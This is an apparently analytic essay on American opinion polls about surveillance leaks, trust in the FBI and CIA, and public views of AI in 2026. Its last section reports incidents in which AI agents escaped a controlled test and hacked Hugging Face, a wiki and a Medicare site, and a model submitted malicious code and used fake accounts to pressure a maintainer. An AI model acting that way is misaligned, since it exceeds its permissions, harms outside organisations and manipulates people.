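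That context is probably the main reason for the swing. People who have just answered questions about threats to the country are likely to think of the damage a leak could do. Naming Snowden cannot explain the low November figure, because Pew also named him in January. The June and January results differ by only 4 points on "served" and 1 on "harmed." Pew put the January question to half the sample, 765 people, so the margin of error for a change from June is about 5 points. On this evidence, opinion of the leak may not have changed.

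Opinion itself could still have changed between the polls. The judge's ruling in December gave Snowden's supporters a strong argument, and Snowden claimed it as vindication. But events could explain all three results only if opinion fell by 15 points over the summer and autumn and then recovered most of that in about ten weeks. Approval of the NSA program was lower in January than in the summer.

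Most people wanted Snowden prosecuted. In June, 54% thought the government should pursue a criminal case against the person responsible for the leak and 38% thought it should not. In January, when the question named Snowden, the figures were 56% and 32%. People who disapproved of the surveillance program were divided in January, with 45% for prosecution and 43% against.

Age divided opinion on the leak much more than party did. In June 2013, 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats thought the leak served the public interest, and 59% of each wanted a prosecution. Among adults under 30, 60% thought the leak served the public interest, compared with 36% of those 65 and over.

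### Who changed their minds

Young people were more critical of the NSA from the start, but they did not account for most of the fall in approval. Between June 2013 and January 2014, approval fell by 8 points among adults under 30, 10 among those aged 30 to 49, 7 among those aged 50 to 64, and 4 among those 65 and older.

Approval fell most among Black Americans, from 60% to 43%, and Hispanic Americans, from 60% to 40%. It fell by only 5 points among white Americans. Even with just 150 people from a group in each survey, the margin of error for a change would be about 13 points, so the falls among Black and Hispanic Americans are probably real. They are consistent with the drop among Democrats generally, since most Black and Hispanic voters supported Democrats.

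Johnson's November 2013 NPR report, *When It Comes To Public Opinion, More News Is Not Good News*, described a Stanford University survey by the political scientist Amy Zegart. People who could explain the NSA's collection of phone data, or could name the director of national intelligence, supported the intelligence agencies less than other people did. Confidence in the accuracy of American intelligence had fallen eight points in a year. Zegart concluded that the NSA's troubles were spreading to the intelligence agencies as a group.

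NPR presented this as a sign that learning about surveillance made people support it less. That may be right, but people who already distrusted the NSA also had more reason to learn how it worked. Gallup had found the same association in May 2006, when 58% of those following the phone-records story very closely disapproved of the program, compared with 51% of all adults. In Zegart's survey, people who watched spy films and television shows had a very favorable view of the NSA, which also has more than one possible explanation.

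Other evidence suggests the opposite. Approval fell by only 3 points among college graduates, from 48% to 45%, but by 13 points among people with some college education. In autumn 2013, Pew also surveyed members of the Council on Foreign Relations, a group of foreign-policy specialists. It found that 68% of them thought the surveillance programs had made the country safer, compared with 39% of the public, and 69% thought Snowden's leak had done harm. Many members had worked in or near government, and their loyalties may have influenced their answers more than their knowledge did.

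Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about NSA surveillance, national security and privacy* (2015) reports that 61% of those who had heard of the programs said they had become less confident that the programs served the public interest. *When Americans approve of government surveillance* (2015), in the government technology trade publication FCW, takes this survey to show that confidence wanes as people learn more. But as with the Afghan logs, people's reports of their own changes of mind are weak evidence. When Pew asked the same question repeatedly, approval was 40% in January 2014 and 42% that spring, so it had stopped falling by then.

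### Slow change after attention had faded

Approval fell after the story was most prominent, some time between late July and January, when visits to web pages about surveillance had mostly returned to normal in Preibusch's data. Downs's cycle describes the loss of interest well, but it does little to explain why people who were no longer paying much attention would turn against a program.

Zaller's theory explains the timing better. In June, leaders of both parties defended the NSA. By late July that agreement was weakening. The House narrowly rejected an amendment to end the bulk collection of phone records, but many members of each party voted for it against their leaders' wishes. Jim Sensenbrenner, a Republican who had helped write the Patriot Act, was preparing a bill to restrict the program, and Dick Durbin, a Democratic ally of Obama in the Senate, said the program went "way too far."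 Approval fell after these politicians spoke out, as Zaller would expect.

His theory also fits the Republicans who moved furthest. Supporters of the Tea Party, a conservative movement hostile to the federal government, followed the story more closely than other Republicans. In June 2013, 65% of them disapproved of the data collection, and 75% had heard a lot about it, compared with 42% of other Republicans. Between October 2010 and July 2013, the share of Tea Party Republicans more worried about civil liberties than about protection rose from 20% to 55%. Among other Republicans it rose from 28% to 40%.

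The idea that attentive partisans follow their leaders fits the Democrats less well. Liberal Democrats had heard more about the program than moderate and conservative Democrats, so they should have been Obama's firmest supporters on this issue. Instead, the share of liberal Democrats more worried about civil liberties rose by 20 points, to 50%, while the share among moderate and conservative Democrats did not change. Liberals may have been listening to critics within their party, or applying views they had formed under Bush. If critical messages from politicians caused the fall in approval after July, college graduates should have been among the first to hear them, yet their approval hardly fell.

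Party cues therefore explain the change of sides between 2006 and 2013 much better than they explain the decline that followed. New disclosures, open criticism from politicians and a less popular president are all plausible causes of the decline, and two or three polls are too few to separate them.

### Foreign publics in 2014

In Pew's 2014 global survey, majorities in most other countries opposed American monitoring of their leaders' or citizens' emails and phone calls. A median of 62% across 43 countries also opposed the American government's monitoring of its own citizens.

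In the United States, 61% opposed monitoring American citizens. Americans were divided over monitoring ordinary people abroad and leaned toward accepting the monitoring of foreign leaders. But in the autumn of 2013, more than half told Pew that monitoring the phones of allied leaders such as Merkel was unacceptable. The word "allied" may explain the difference, or the anger over Merkel's phone may have passed. The global survey measured opinion a year after the leak, but not how far the leak had changed it.

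### Islamic State and the USA Freedom Act

By early 2015 Americans were again more worried about terrorism than about civil liberties. In January, 49% worried more that antiterrorism policies did not go far enough to protect the country, while 37% worried more that they went too far in restricting civil liberties. The lead for civil liberties had already shrunk to 44% against 39% by November 2013, before Islamic State captured much of northern Iraq and killed American hostages in 2014. The group's rise probably strengthened a shift that had already begun.

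Opinion of the surveillance itself did not recover in the same way. In spring 2014, 54% still disapproved of the data collection. That spring, 74% said Americans should not have to give up privacy and freedom to be safe from terrorism, up from 60% in December 2004, but the 2004 question asked about giving up "more" privacy and freedom, which makes the rise harder to judge. In 2015 a majority still opposed the bulk collection of data on Americans, a view compatible with wanting more protection from terrorism.

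On June 2, 2015, Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records and left the records with the phone companies. It was the main change in American law to follow the leak, and it came almost two years after the first story.

Sustained public pressure does not convincingly explain the vote. Six months after the leak, a majority disapproved of the program, but attention had faded, and Johnson reported that most Americans did not rank surveillance as a top issue. The House had rejected limits in July 2013, when the story was fresh and public pressure should have had its best chance of success, and an earlier version of the Freedom Act had failed in the Senate in November 2014.

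The Patriot Act provision that the government used to justify the program expired on June 1, 2015. Until then, the NSA's defenders could protect the program by blocking every reform bill, but now they needed a new law to save any part of it. In May, an appeals court had ruled that the existing law did not authorize the collection. Judge Gerald Lynch wrote that he would expect "substantial debate" before the government built up such large stores of private records (quoted in Pew Research Center, 2015).

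Polls taken around the vote show no strong demand for reform. In Rasmussen Reports' *NSA*, only 32% of likely voters thought the legal system protected national security too much at the expense of individual rights, while 27% thought the reverse and 35% thought the balance was about right. The question was about the legal system in general, so it is only a rough guide to opinion of the bill. Rasmussen also reported that Americans' opinion of the NSA was improving as they grew more worried about Islamic terrorism. In YouGov's *Poll Results* (2015), from the same week, 40% thought Snowden had done the right thing, 33% the wrong thing, and 27% were not sure.

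The leak made the vote possible, because Congress and the courts could hardly have argued publicly about a secret program. Continuing disapproval may also have made it harder for members to renew the old provision unchanged. But they voted only because the law was expiring, and the act passed long after most people had stopped following the story.

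## Trust in the intelligence agencies, 2015 to 2026

People can object to a surveillance program and still think well of the agency that runs it. Most Americans still disapproved of the NSA's data collection in spring 2014, but in January 2015, 51% told Pew they viewed the agency favorably and 37% unfavorably. Of the agencies in that survey, only the Internal Revenue Service was less well liked, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In post-Snowden era, NSA maintains surprisingly favorable image*. Pew had found almost the same split in October 2013 (54% to 35%). Both surveys came after the leak, so they can't show whether the NSA's favorability fell in the summer of 2013.

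In January 2015, under President Obama, Pew Research Center (2015) found Republicans 11 points less favorable than Democrats toward the NSA but 18 points more favorable toward the CIA (64% to 46%). The gap on the CIA had recently widened, probably because Senate Democrats had published their report on CIA interrogations the month before. People's views of an agency therefore depended both on which party held the White House and on which party's leaders were criticizing the agency.

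### Gallup's series for the CIA and FBI

Gallup has the longest series that uses a single question. Since 2003 it has asked whether various federal agencies, not including the NSA, are doing an excellent, good, only fair or poor job. The table shows the share who answered "excellent" or "good." The figures up to 2023 come from Gallup (2023) and those for 2024 from Gallup (2024). For 2025, Gallup's *Americans' Job Ratings of Six Key U.S. Agencies Worsen* (2025) reports a 10-point fall for the CIA and puts the FBI between 36% and 42%.

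| Poll | CIA (%) | FBI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | 45 | 53 |
| July 2009 | 47 | 58 |
| May 2013 | 40 | 55 |
| November 2014 | 49 | 59 |
| December 2017 | 57 | 58 |
| April 2019 | 60 | 57 |
| September 2021 | 41 | 44 |
| September 2022 | 52 | 50 |
| September 2023 | 46 | 46 |
| September 2024 | 40 | 41 |
| September 2025 | about 30 | 36–42 |

Gallup finished its 2013 poll on May 21, two weeks before the first Snowden story. When it asked again 17 months later, the CIA's rating was 9 points higher and the FBI's was 4 points higher. The margin of error for a change between two such polls is about 5.7 points, so the CIA's rise was probably real.

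The May 2013 figures may have been unusually low. The IRS had just admitted giving extra scrutiny to conservative groups, and only 27% thought it was doing a good job, compared with 41% in November 2014. Seven agencies other than the CIA and FBI appear in both polls, and their ratings rose by an average of 3 points. But the 2014 ratings of the CIA and FBI also match or slightly exceed their 2009 ratings, which predate the scandals of 2013.

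The leak therefore had no visible effect on the CIA's or FBI's rating by late 2014. The ratings may still have fallen temporarily, because 17 months is long enough for them to drop and recover, and Zegart's surveys found that confidence in the accuracy of American intelligence fell during 2013. Snowden's documents were also mainly about the NSA, for which Gallup has no comparable figures.

Later events are harder to reconcile with the idea that leaks reduce trust in the agencies. In March 2017 WikiLeaks published a large set of documents on the CIA's hacking tools. That December the CIA's rating was 8 points higher than in 2014, and in April 2019 it reached 60%, the highest in the series, before the large falls.

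The FBI's positive rating hardly moved between 2014 and 2019, but the share who thought it was doing a poor job rose from 8% to 19%. Some people who had been lukewarm or had no opinion were becoming hostile. The CIA's positive rating fell from 46% in 2023 to 40% in 2024, but nearly all of this apparent decline was due to a jump in the share with no opinion, from 1% to 12%. Among people who gave a rating, the positive share was 46% in 2023 and 45% in 2024. Leaving out people with no opinion hardly alters the drop from 2019 to 2021.

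### WikiLeaks and the 2016 election

In July 2016, just before the Democratic convention, WikiLeaks published emails from the Democratic National Committee. In October it began publishing the emails of John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign. American intelligence agencies concluded that Russian military intelligence had stolen both sets. Donald Trump, the Republican candidate, told a rally, "I love WikiLeaks."

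Republicans also came to like WikiLeaks. In YouGov polls for *The Economist*, its net favorability among Republicans (the favorable share minus the unfavorable share) rose from −47 in the summer of 2013 to +27 in December 2016. Among Democrats it fell from −3 to −28. The 74-point change among Republicans is far larger than sampling error could produce.

The polls are more than three years apart. WikiLeaks was helping Snowden travel from Hong Kong to Moscow in the summer of the earlier poll, which may have made Republicans especially hostile to WikiLeaks. But they had been hostile since at least 2010, when it released the diplomatic cables.

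Republican voters and leaders both condemned the 2010 cables leak, even though it embarrassed a Democratic administration and Clinton's State Department. By 2016, Trump, the party's candidate, was praising WikiLeaks and reading from the emails at rallies. Leaders' cues therefore seem to explain Republican opinion better than a simple liking for leaks that embarrass the other party. But the cables could also plausibly endanger soldiers and informants, whereas the emails mostly showed party officials and campaign staff talking about politics. A Republican who cared about military secrets could object to the first leak and enjoy the second without taking a cue from Trump.

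### The Russia investigation

The FBI began investigating possible links between Trump's campaign and Russia in the summer of 2016. Trump fired the FBI's director, James Comey, in May 2017, and a special counsel, Robert Mueller, took over the investigation. By December, Trump was describing the bureau's reputation as "in tatters."

That month Gallup asked about 13 agencies that it had last covered in 2014. Republicans had become more positive about 12 of them, as one would expect with their party back in the White House. The exception was the FBI, whose rating fell from 62% to 49% among Republicans and rose from 60% to 69% among Democrats. The overall figure stayed the same because these changes canceled out, as opposite shifts in the two parties had on phone records between 2006 and 2013.

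Over the same period, the CIA's rating rose by 10 points in both parties, to 62% among Republicans and 60% among Democrats. Yet the CIA had joined the FBI and NSA in concluding that Russia tried to help Trump win, and Trump had attacked the intelligence agencies as a group before taking office. If Republicans had been reacting to that conclusion, their rating of the CIA should have fallen too. By the end of 2017, though, Trump was complaining mostly about the FBI, and Mike Pompeo, a former Republican congressman, was running the CIA.

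Cues from Trump are therefore a good explanation for the pattern, and Gallup thought Republicans had "absorbed that message." But Republicans may also have been reacting to the investigation itself. Earlier that December, news outlets reported that an FBI agent who worked on the case had sent text messages disparaging Trump. A Republican who read about the messages might have lost confidence in the FBI without any cue from Trump.

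A February 2018 telephone poll by Pew Research Center showed a similar division but higher support. It found that 66% viewed the FBI favorably and 23% unfavorably. The favorable share was 78% among Democrats and Democratic leaners and 55% among Republicans and Republican leaners, the widest gap in seven years. Pew's figures are probably higher than Gallup's largely because it is easier to have a generally favorable view of an agency than to call its work excellent or good.

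Republican opinion then recovered somewhat. By September 2019, majorities of both parties again viewed the FBI favorably, according to a Pew report quoted by beSpacific. Mueller had finished the investigation that spring, and Trump had appointed the FBI's new director.

### The search of Mar-a-Lago

On August 8, 2022, FBI agents searched Mar-a-Lago, Trump's home in Florida, for classified documents. Gallup began a survey about three weeks later. Its *Government Agency Ratings* (2022) reported that 79% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the FBI was doing an excellent or good job.

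Most of the Republican decline had happened before the search. The FBI's rating among Republicans had not changed meaningfully since September 2021, while its rating among Democrats had risen by 13 points.

The CIA is a useful comparison because it took no part in the search of Trump's home. Its rating rose by 14 points among Democrats over that year, almost the same as the FBI's, so the search need not explain why Democrats thought better of the FBI. Among Republicans, the CIA's rating rose by 13 points while the FBI's stayed flat. The search may have prevented a similar rise for the FBI, but the CIA also had its own reason to recover. Gallup's 2021 poll came just after the Taliban took Kabul, when critics were blaming the CIA for misjudging how long the Afghan government would last. The 13-point difference is therefore an upper estimate of the search's effect on the FBI's rating among Republicans,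 and the real effect could have been much smaller.

A year later, Gallup found that 24% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats rated the FBI positively, while 42% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats thought it was doing a poor job. The parties had also divided over the CIA, which 34% of Republicans and 67% of Democrats rated positively, though their ratings had been almost level in 2017. The FBI question went to only about 220 Republicans and 190 Democrats, but gaps this large are well beyond the margin of error.

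### Did the parties change places in 2025?

After Trump returned to office in January 2025, the two parties' supporters switched positions on the FBI. In Gallup's September 2025 poll, 51% of Republicans and Republican leaners rated it positively, 28 points more than Democrats and Democratic leaners. The radio station WJBC reported that the FBI's rating had risen 28 points among Republicans since 2024 and fallen 41 among Democrats, which implies 2024 ratings of 23% and 64%.

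| FBI doing an excellent or good job (Gallup) | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | 62 | 60 |
| December 2017 | 49 | 69 |
| September 2022 | 29 | 79 |
| September 2023 | 24 | 69 |
| September 2024, with leaners | 23 | 64 |
| September 2025, with leaners | 51 | 23 |

The last two rows include people who lean toward a party, so they differ slightly from the others, but this cannot account for changes of 28 and 41 points within a year. Trump had replaced the FBI's leadership. During the poll, the bureau helped catch the man who murdered the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, which may have raised its standing among Republicans a little.

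Pew's surveys confirm the switch. The share of Republicans with a favorable view of the FBI rose from 38% in 2023 to 54% in 2025, according to Pew figures reported in JNS's *Improving GOP views of US agencies maybe tied to Trump admin*. Kiley and Cerda (2025) explain in *Republicans' Views of Justice Department, FBI Rebound* that Pew's online surveys began in 2023 and cannot be combined with the earlier telephone series. Online respondents see a "not sure" option, and more of them choose it. Among all adults, the FBI's favorability was 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 48% in 2025, a decline that barely reflects how much views changed within each party.

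Kiley and Cerda found changes of about the same size for the Justice Department, whose rating rose 18 points among Republicans and fell 27 among Democrats in a year. In the older telephone surveys, people also tended to view the department more favorably when their party held the presidency, but the gaps were smaller. In *When Power Changes Hands, Opinions of Enforcement Agencies Flip*, a column in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Tuccille (2025) took the results as evidence that people judge these agencies by who controls them.

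The CIA's job rating fell to 30%, its lowest on record, in Gallup's 2025 poll, as a 34-point drop among Democrats outweighed gains among Republicans. It is less clear whether the CIA became unpopular. In an April 2026 poll of 1,516 registered voters by The Argument, an online magazine, 45% viewed the CIA favorably and 50% viewed the FBI favorably. Rasmussen Reports' *46% View CIA Favorably* found nearly the same for the CIA among likely voters that June. These results are compatible with Gallup's, since someone with a mildly favorable view of an agency might well rate its job performance "only fair."

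The most recent figures for the FBI come from a Pew survey of 5,062 adults that ended on October 4, 2026. *How Americans View Federal Agencies* (Atske, 2026) reports that 48% viewed the FBI favorably and 36% unfavorably, the same as in August 2025. Over the same period, favorable views of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention fell from 53% to 47%.

### Leaks, leaders or general distrust

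If the leaks had a delayed effect, the agencies they exposed should have lost more trust than other agencies. Gallup's *Job Ratings of Many Key Federal Agencies Decline* (2021) allows a rough test, since it covers 13 agencies in both 2019 and 2021. The CIA's rating fell by 19 points and the FBI's by 13, while ratings of the other 11 fell by an average of 9.5. Factors particular to each agency may therefore explain about 9.5 points of the CIA's fall and 3.5 points of the FBI's. The rating of the CDC, a health agency, fell the most, by 24 points, and the Postal Service's fell by 17.

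The CIA's extra loss has a more recent explanation than Snowden or WikiLeaks. Democrats rated most agencies higher in 2021 than in 2019 because Joe Biden had replaced Trump, but they rated the CIA lower. Both that drop and the 11-point recovery a year later are consistent with disappointment over Afghanistan. There is no reason that damage from documents published in 2010 or 2013 would appear in 2021 and then largely disappear.

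The leaks could still have had an indirect effect that these polls cannot detect. Before Snowden, few Americans had heard of the secret court that approves intelligence surveillance. When Republicans learned that the FBI had used that court to monitor a former Trump campaign adviser, they could connect the news to what they had already heard about secret surveillance. This is plausible, but testing it would require interviews with the same people in both 2013 and 2018.

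Cues from party leaders are a much better explanation than the leaks for which party trusts an agency. They explain why the FBI was the only agency to lose Republican support in 2017 and why the parties switched positions in 2025. A general decline in trust in government could not produce either result, because it would move both parties in the same direction.

Ratings have fallen since 2019 by more than partisanship alone can explain. If Republicans and Democrats had only swapped views when the presidency changed hands, the average would have stayed about the same. Between 2019 and 2022, Gallup's average rating for ten agencies fell from 58% to 32% among Republicans and rose only from 54% to 62% among Democrats. Among independents, who have no president from their own party, it fell from 56% to 42%. In the 2025 poll, with a Republican president back in office, Republicans still rated only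 the Department of Homeland Security higher than they had in 2019, while Democrats rated every agency lower.

Trust in government as a whole and trust in the CIA have not always moved together. Government Executive's *Which agencies do Americans think are doing a good job?* (2025) mentions a separate survey in which 33% trusted the federal government, up 10 points from 2024, while the CIA's rating in Gallup's polling fell 10 points. By autumn 2026, trust in government had fallen. *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reports record lows for trust in the government's handling of domestic and international problems, and in all three branches. An Associated Press poll reported in Fortune's *Six in 10 Americans don't trust what the federal government tells them* (2026) found that trust in government information had fallen since 2024 on subjects from the economy to elections.

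Some of this decline came from the president's own party. Jones (2026), in *U.S. Cabinet Department Job Ratings Worse This Year*, found that job ratings for the Defense, State and Justice Departments were at new lows that October. Chalfant (2026), in *Cabinet agencies see declining Republican support, poll finds*, reports that only 27% of Americans viewed the State and Justice Departments positively. The theory that people trust whatever their own president controls does not predict falling Republican support in the second year of a Republican administration. The decline may not have extended to the intelligence agencies, since Pew found opinion of the FBI unchanged.

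Most likely, party leaders determine who trusts the FBI and CIA at a given moment, while a broader loss of confidence in government since 2019 has lowered the average level of trust. Both processes could have started without a leak of secret documents.

### Section 702 and opposition to surveillance powers

People can distrust an agency without opposing its powers. A Republican who thought Comey had abused the FBI's authority might want a new director rather than a new law. The best test of whether distrust leads to opposition is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows the government to collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. PRISM operates under it. The collection also picks up Americans' messages with foreigners, which FBI agents can search.

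Congress renewed the law in January 2018, a month after Gallup recorded the fall in Republicans' opinion of the FBI. Most Republicans voted for it, and Trump signed it. At that point, Republican leaders were attacking the people who ran the FBI while defending the surveillance program.

By the next renewal, opinion had turned against warrantless surveillance. In a March 2023 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, 28% of respondents supported the government listening without a warrant to phone calls made outside the United States, and 44% opposed it. The question did not say whether the callers were foreigners, so it measures opinion on Section 702 only roughly. Pollsters seldom ask about the law by name, presumably because few people would recognize it.

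The same survey found that 48% of respondents thought it was sometimes necessary to give up some rights and freedoms to prevent terrorism, down from 54% in 2021 and nearly two-thirds in 2011. The share fell from 69% in 2011 to 44% in 2023 among Republicans and changed much less among Democrats.

A Democrat was president in both 2011 and 2023, so the president's party alone does not explain the change among Republicans. Fading fear of terrorism could explain a decline, but it should have affected Democrats about as much. A likely cause is therefore the FBI's treatment of Trump and what Republican politicians said about it. In this case, distrust of the agency seems to have led to distrust of its powers. Under Bush, most Republicans had supported monitoring terrorism suspects without a court's permission.

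Republican politicians had moved as well. On April 10, 2024, Trump urged Congress on social media to "KILL FISA," the law that contains Section 702. Two days later the House voted on an amendment requiring a warrant before agents could search the collected data for Americans' messages. Republicans supported it 128 to 86, and Democrats opposed it 126 to 84. The amendment failed in a 212–212 tie, and Congress renewed the law that month without it.

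## Opinion of AI during the disclosures of 2026

Most Americans already had doubts about artificial intelligence when they learned, in the summer and autumn of 2026, that AI systems had broken into other organizations' computers. The systems were agents, meaning AI models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Most of them belonged to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The public heard about these and related incidents in several ways:

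- July, company disclosure: OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had got out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It did so only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, according to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary with two co-authors.
- September 4, outside discovery: Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German-language wiki. OpenAI had kept the incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it.
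- September 23, late company disclosure: *The New York Times* reported that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare site. The breach dated from June, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).
- September 28, press report that the company confirmed: OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief said the model fell short in tests of whether it behaves as intended, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).
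- October, official report: The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, described a July test in which a model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic submitted malicious code to a real software project. The model also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's account is *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).
- October 16, company disclosures: By this date OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).
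- November 24, the closest to a leak: Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reported for the news site Axios that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' unreleased models were too dangerous to release. The story cited more than two dozen sources.

Only the Axios story resembles the leaks of 2004 to 2013. Its sources described internal debates that neither company had announced, though the story is based on what they told a reporter rather than on published documents.

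Warnings from inside the industry reached the public at the same time. In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and attacked its safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns (Curi, 2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*). Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading American companies to cooperate in slowing AI development. Many of the autumn polls followed within two weeks, so their results do not separate worry about the hacks from worry prompted by Coxon's resignation or by chief executives' calls for a slowdown.

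### Doubts that came first

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that recruited people at random. In one of them, Pew interviewed 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28, before the Hugging Face breach became public. Pew found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. The concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one when Pew first asked in 2021, and by more than five to one in June 2026. The 2021 question included a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs," which may explain a little of the difference.

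*The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) provides the other useful baseline. In telephone interviews with 1,397 adults from March 19 to 23, 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, a share that was already growing, and 34% thought it would do more good than harm.

Majorities also wanted rules for AI before anything went publicly wrong. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a 2025 poll in which 80% thought the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. In a September 2024 YouGov poll, 72% wanted more regulation of the AI industry, up 15 points in a year. Public Citizen advocates tighter regulation, so it had a reason to select favorable polls, but both results match later findings by other pollsters.

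Some polls published during the disclosures measured earlier opinion, so they cannot show a reaction to the hacks. Pew published its June results on September 16, a week after Coxon's resignation made the news. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reported on October 20 that fears of AI had entered the top ten in Chapman University's annual survey for the first time, with harm to the political process in third place. Chapman had collected the responses in the spring.

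### What people feared in September and October

A *Politico* poll of more than 2,000 American adults, published on September 16, found that about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). Only 22% thought the risk was very small or nonexistent. Two days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

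The Quinnipiac University Poll's second *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival." Of those surveyed, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser takes this to mean that 73% believe the risk exists. But the words "could potentially" make it easy to express some concern, and a person who is "somewhat concerned" may think the danger remote. The *Politico* result is better evidence on this point because that question was about likelihood.

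The incidents of that summer involved AI agents doing harm by themselves, but even then most people were more worried about humans misusing AI. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing harm by themselves.

In an Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults conducted October 9–13 for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, 17% called AI an "extremely bad" thing for society and 2% called it "extremely good." Strong opinions were mostly negative, but most respondents did not express one.

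After the earlier leaks, pollsters could ask whether the leaker had served or harmed the public. In 2026 the companies were warning about their own products, so the comparable question is whether people believed them. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% said they had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Yet only 26% in the *Politico* poll thought the industry's talk of human extinction was a marketing stunt. People may give more weight to a warning when it seems to go against the speaker's interests. But those who didn't think it was a stunt didn't necessarily believe the warning, and some were probably unsure.

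### Slow down, pause or stop

Most people wanted AI development to slow down, but far fewer wanted it to stop, and how many wanted it to stop depended heavily on the choices a pollster offered. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults from September 17 to 20, 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing (Reuters, 2026, *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*). In the *Politico* poll, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause. Quinnipiac gave people four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. Evidently, some people who would accept a pause when the main alternative is carrying on prefer a slowdown when offered one. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

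The disclosures do not appear to have increased the share of people who thought AI was moving too fast. The earliest figures in the table below come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The latest come from Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), which reports on a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, and from Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). YouGov conducted the July poll for *The Economist*. The last column leaves out people who were unsure or did not answer.

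| Poll, 2026 | Too fast (%) | About right (%) | Too slow (%) | Too fast, among those with a view (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 17–23 | 63 | 19 | 2 | 75 |
| YouGov, July 25–27 | 63 | 24 | 2 | 71 |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 64 | 27 | 8 | 65 |

The overall share hardly moved in seven months. The fall in the last column probably does not mean people became more relaxed. In February, 16% told Pew they were not sure, while almost everyone in the September poll chose one of the three speeds. If the AP-NORC format pushed undecided people to choose, many may have settled on "about right." The three pollsters also recruit people differently. But a large rise in alarm about the pace of AI should have shown up despite these differences, and it did not.

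Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% gave that answer in a May *Economist*/YouGov survey, 8 points more than the same pollster found in July. The two questions were worded differently, so neither figure should be given too much weight on its own, and the lower July result doesn't show that the Hugging Face hack reassured people.

### "Rising quickly" and "little changed"

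Two September polls seem to contradict each other. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a survey from September 18 to 21. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March, which Quinnipiac described as "little changed." The share expecting more good was 34% both times.

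Quinnipiac's figures do not establish a rise. A random sample of 1,397 has a margin of error of 2.6 points. If the September sample was about the same size, the margin of error for the change between the two polls is at least 3.7 points, so opinion on this question could have stayed the same.

The two pollsters asked about different things, though. Quinnipiac asked people to weigh AI's harm against its good in their own daily lives. Someone who drafts emails with a chatbot could expect AI to help them and still fear what a hostile agent might do to a hospital. Americans made a similar distinction in 2006, when more of them disapproved of the NSA's phone-records program than worried about their own records.

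Quinnipiac's question also measures only the direction of people's opinions. Someone who expects AI to do slightly more harm than good gives the same answer as someone who expects it to be disastrous. If the disclosures mainly alarmed people who were already negative, the 55% would not have changed. YouGov asked how serious the risks of AI were, so the share answering "very serious" could grow as those people became more alarmed.

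Another YouGov trend, *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, compares 2023 with September 2026, and most of the rise could have happened before the first hack. Quinnipiac's two polls were taken six months apart, before and after the July disclosure, so they are a better test of the disclosures' effect on answers to Quinnipiac's question.

Reuters/Ipsos is the only one of these polls with a monthly comparison. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. Reuters called this the highest level since the poll began asking the question, which was only in March. The margin of error for a change between two polls of that size is about 4.2 points, so the 3-point rise could be chance. Half of the respondents said the impact was neither positive nor negative or gave no opinion, so overall opinion could still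 shift considerably.

There is also a little evidence from abroad. In September, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described growing concern in Britain after a week of warnings about AI. American party politics is very unlikely to explain a rise there, so the warnings themselves may have had some effect in both countries.

The news of August and September most likely made some people more alarmed about the dangers of AI to society. It did not noticeably change how many people expected AI to make them worse off, or how many thought it was being developed too fast.

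### The parties move apart

In 2023, with Joe Biden in office, similar shares of liberals (42%) and conservatives (45%) worried that AI would cause the end of humanity. By September 2026, with Donald Trump in office, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%. This fits the definition of partisan sorting, except that YouGov divided people by ideology rather than party.

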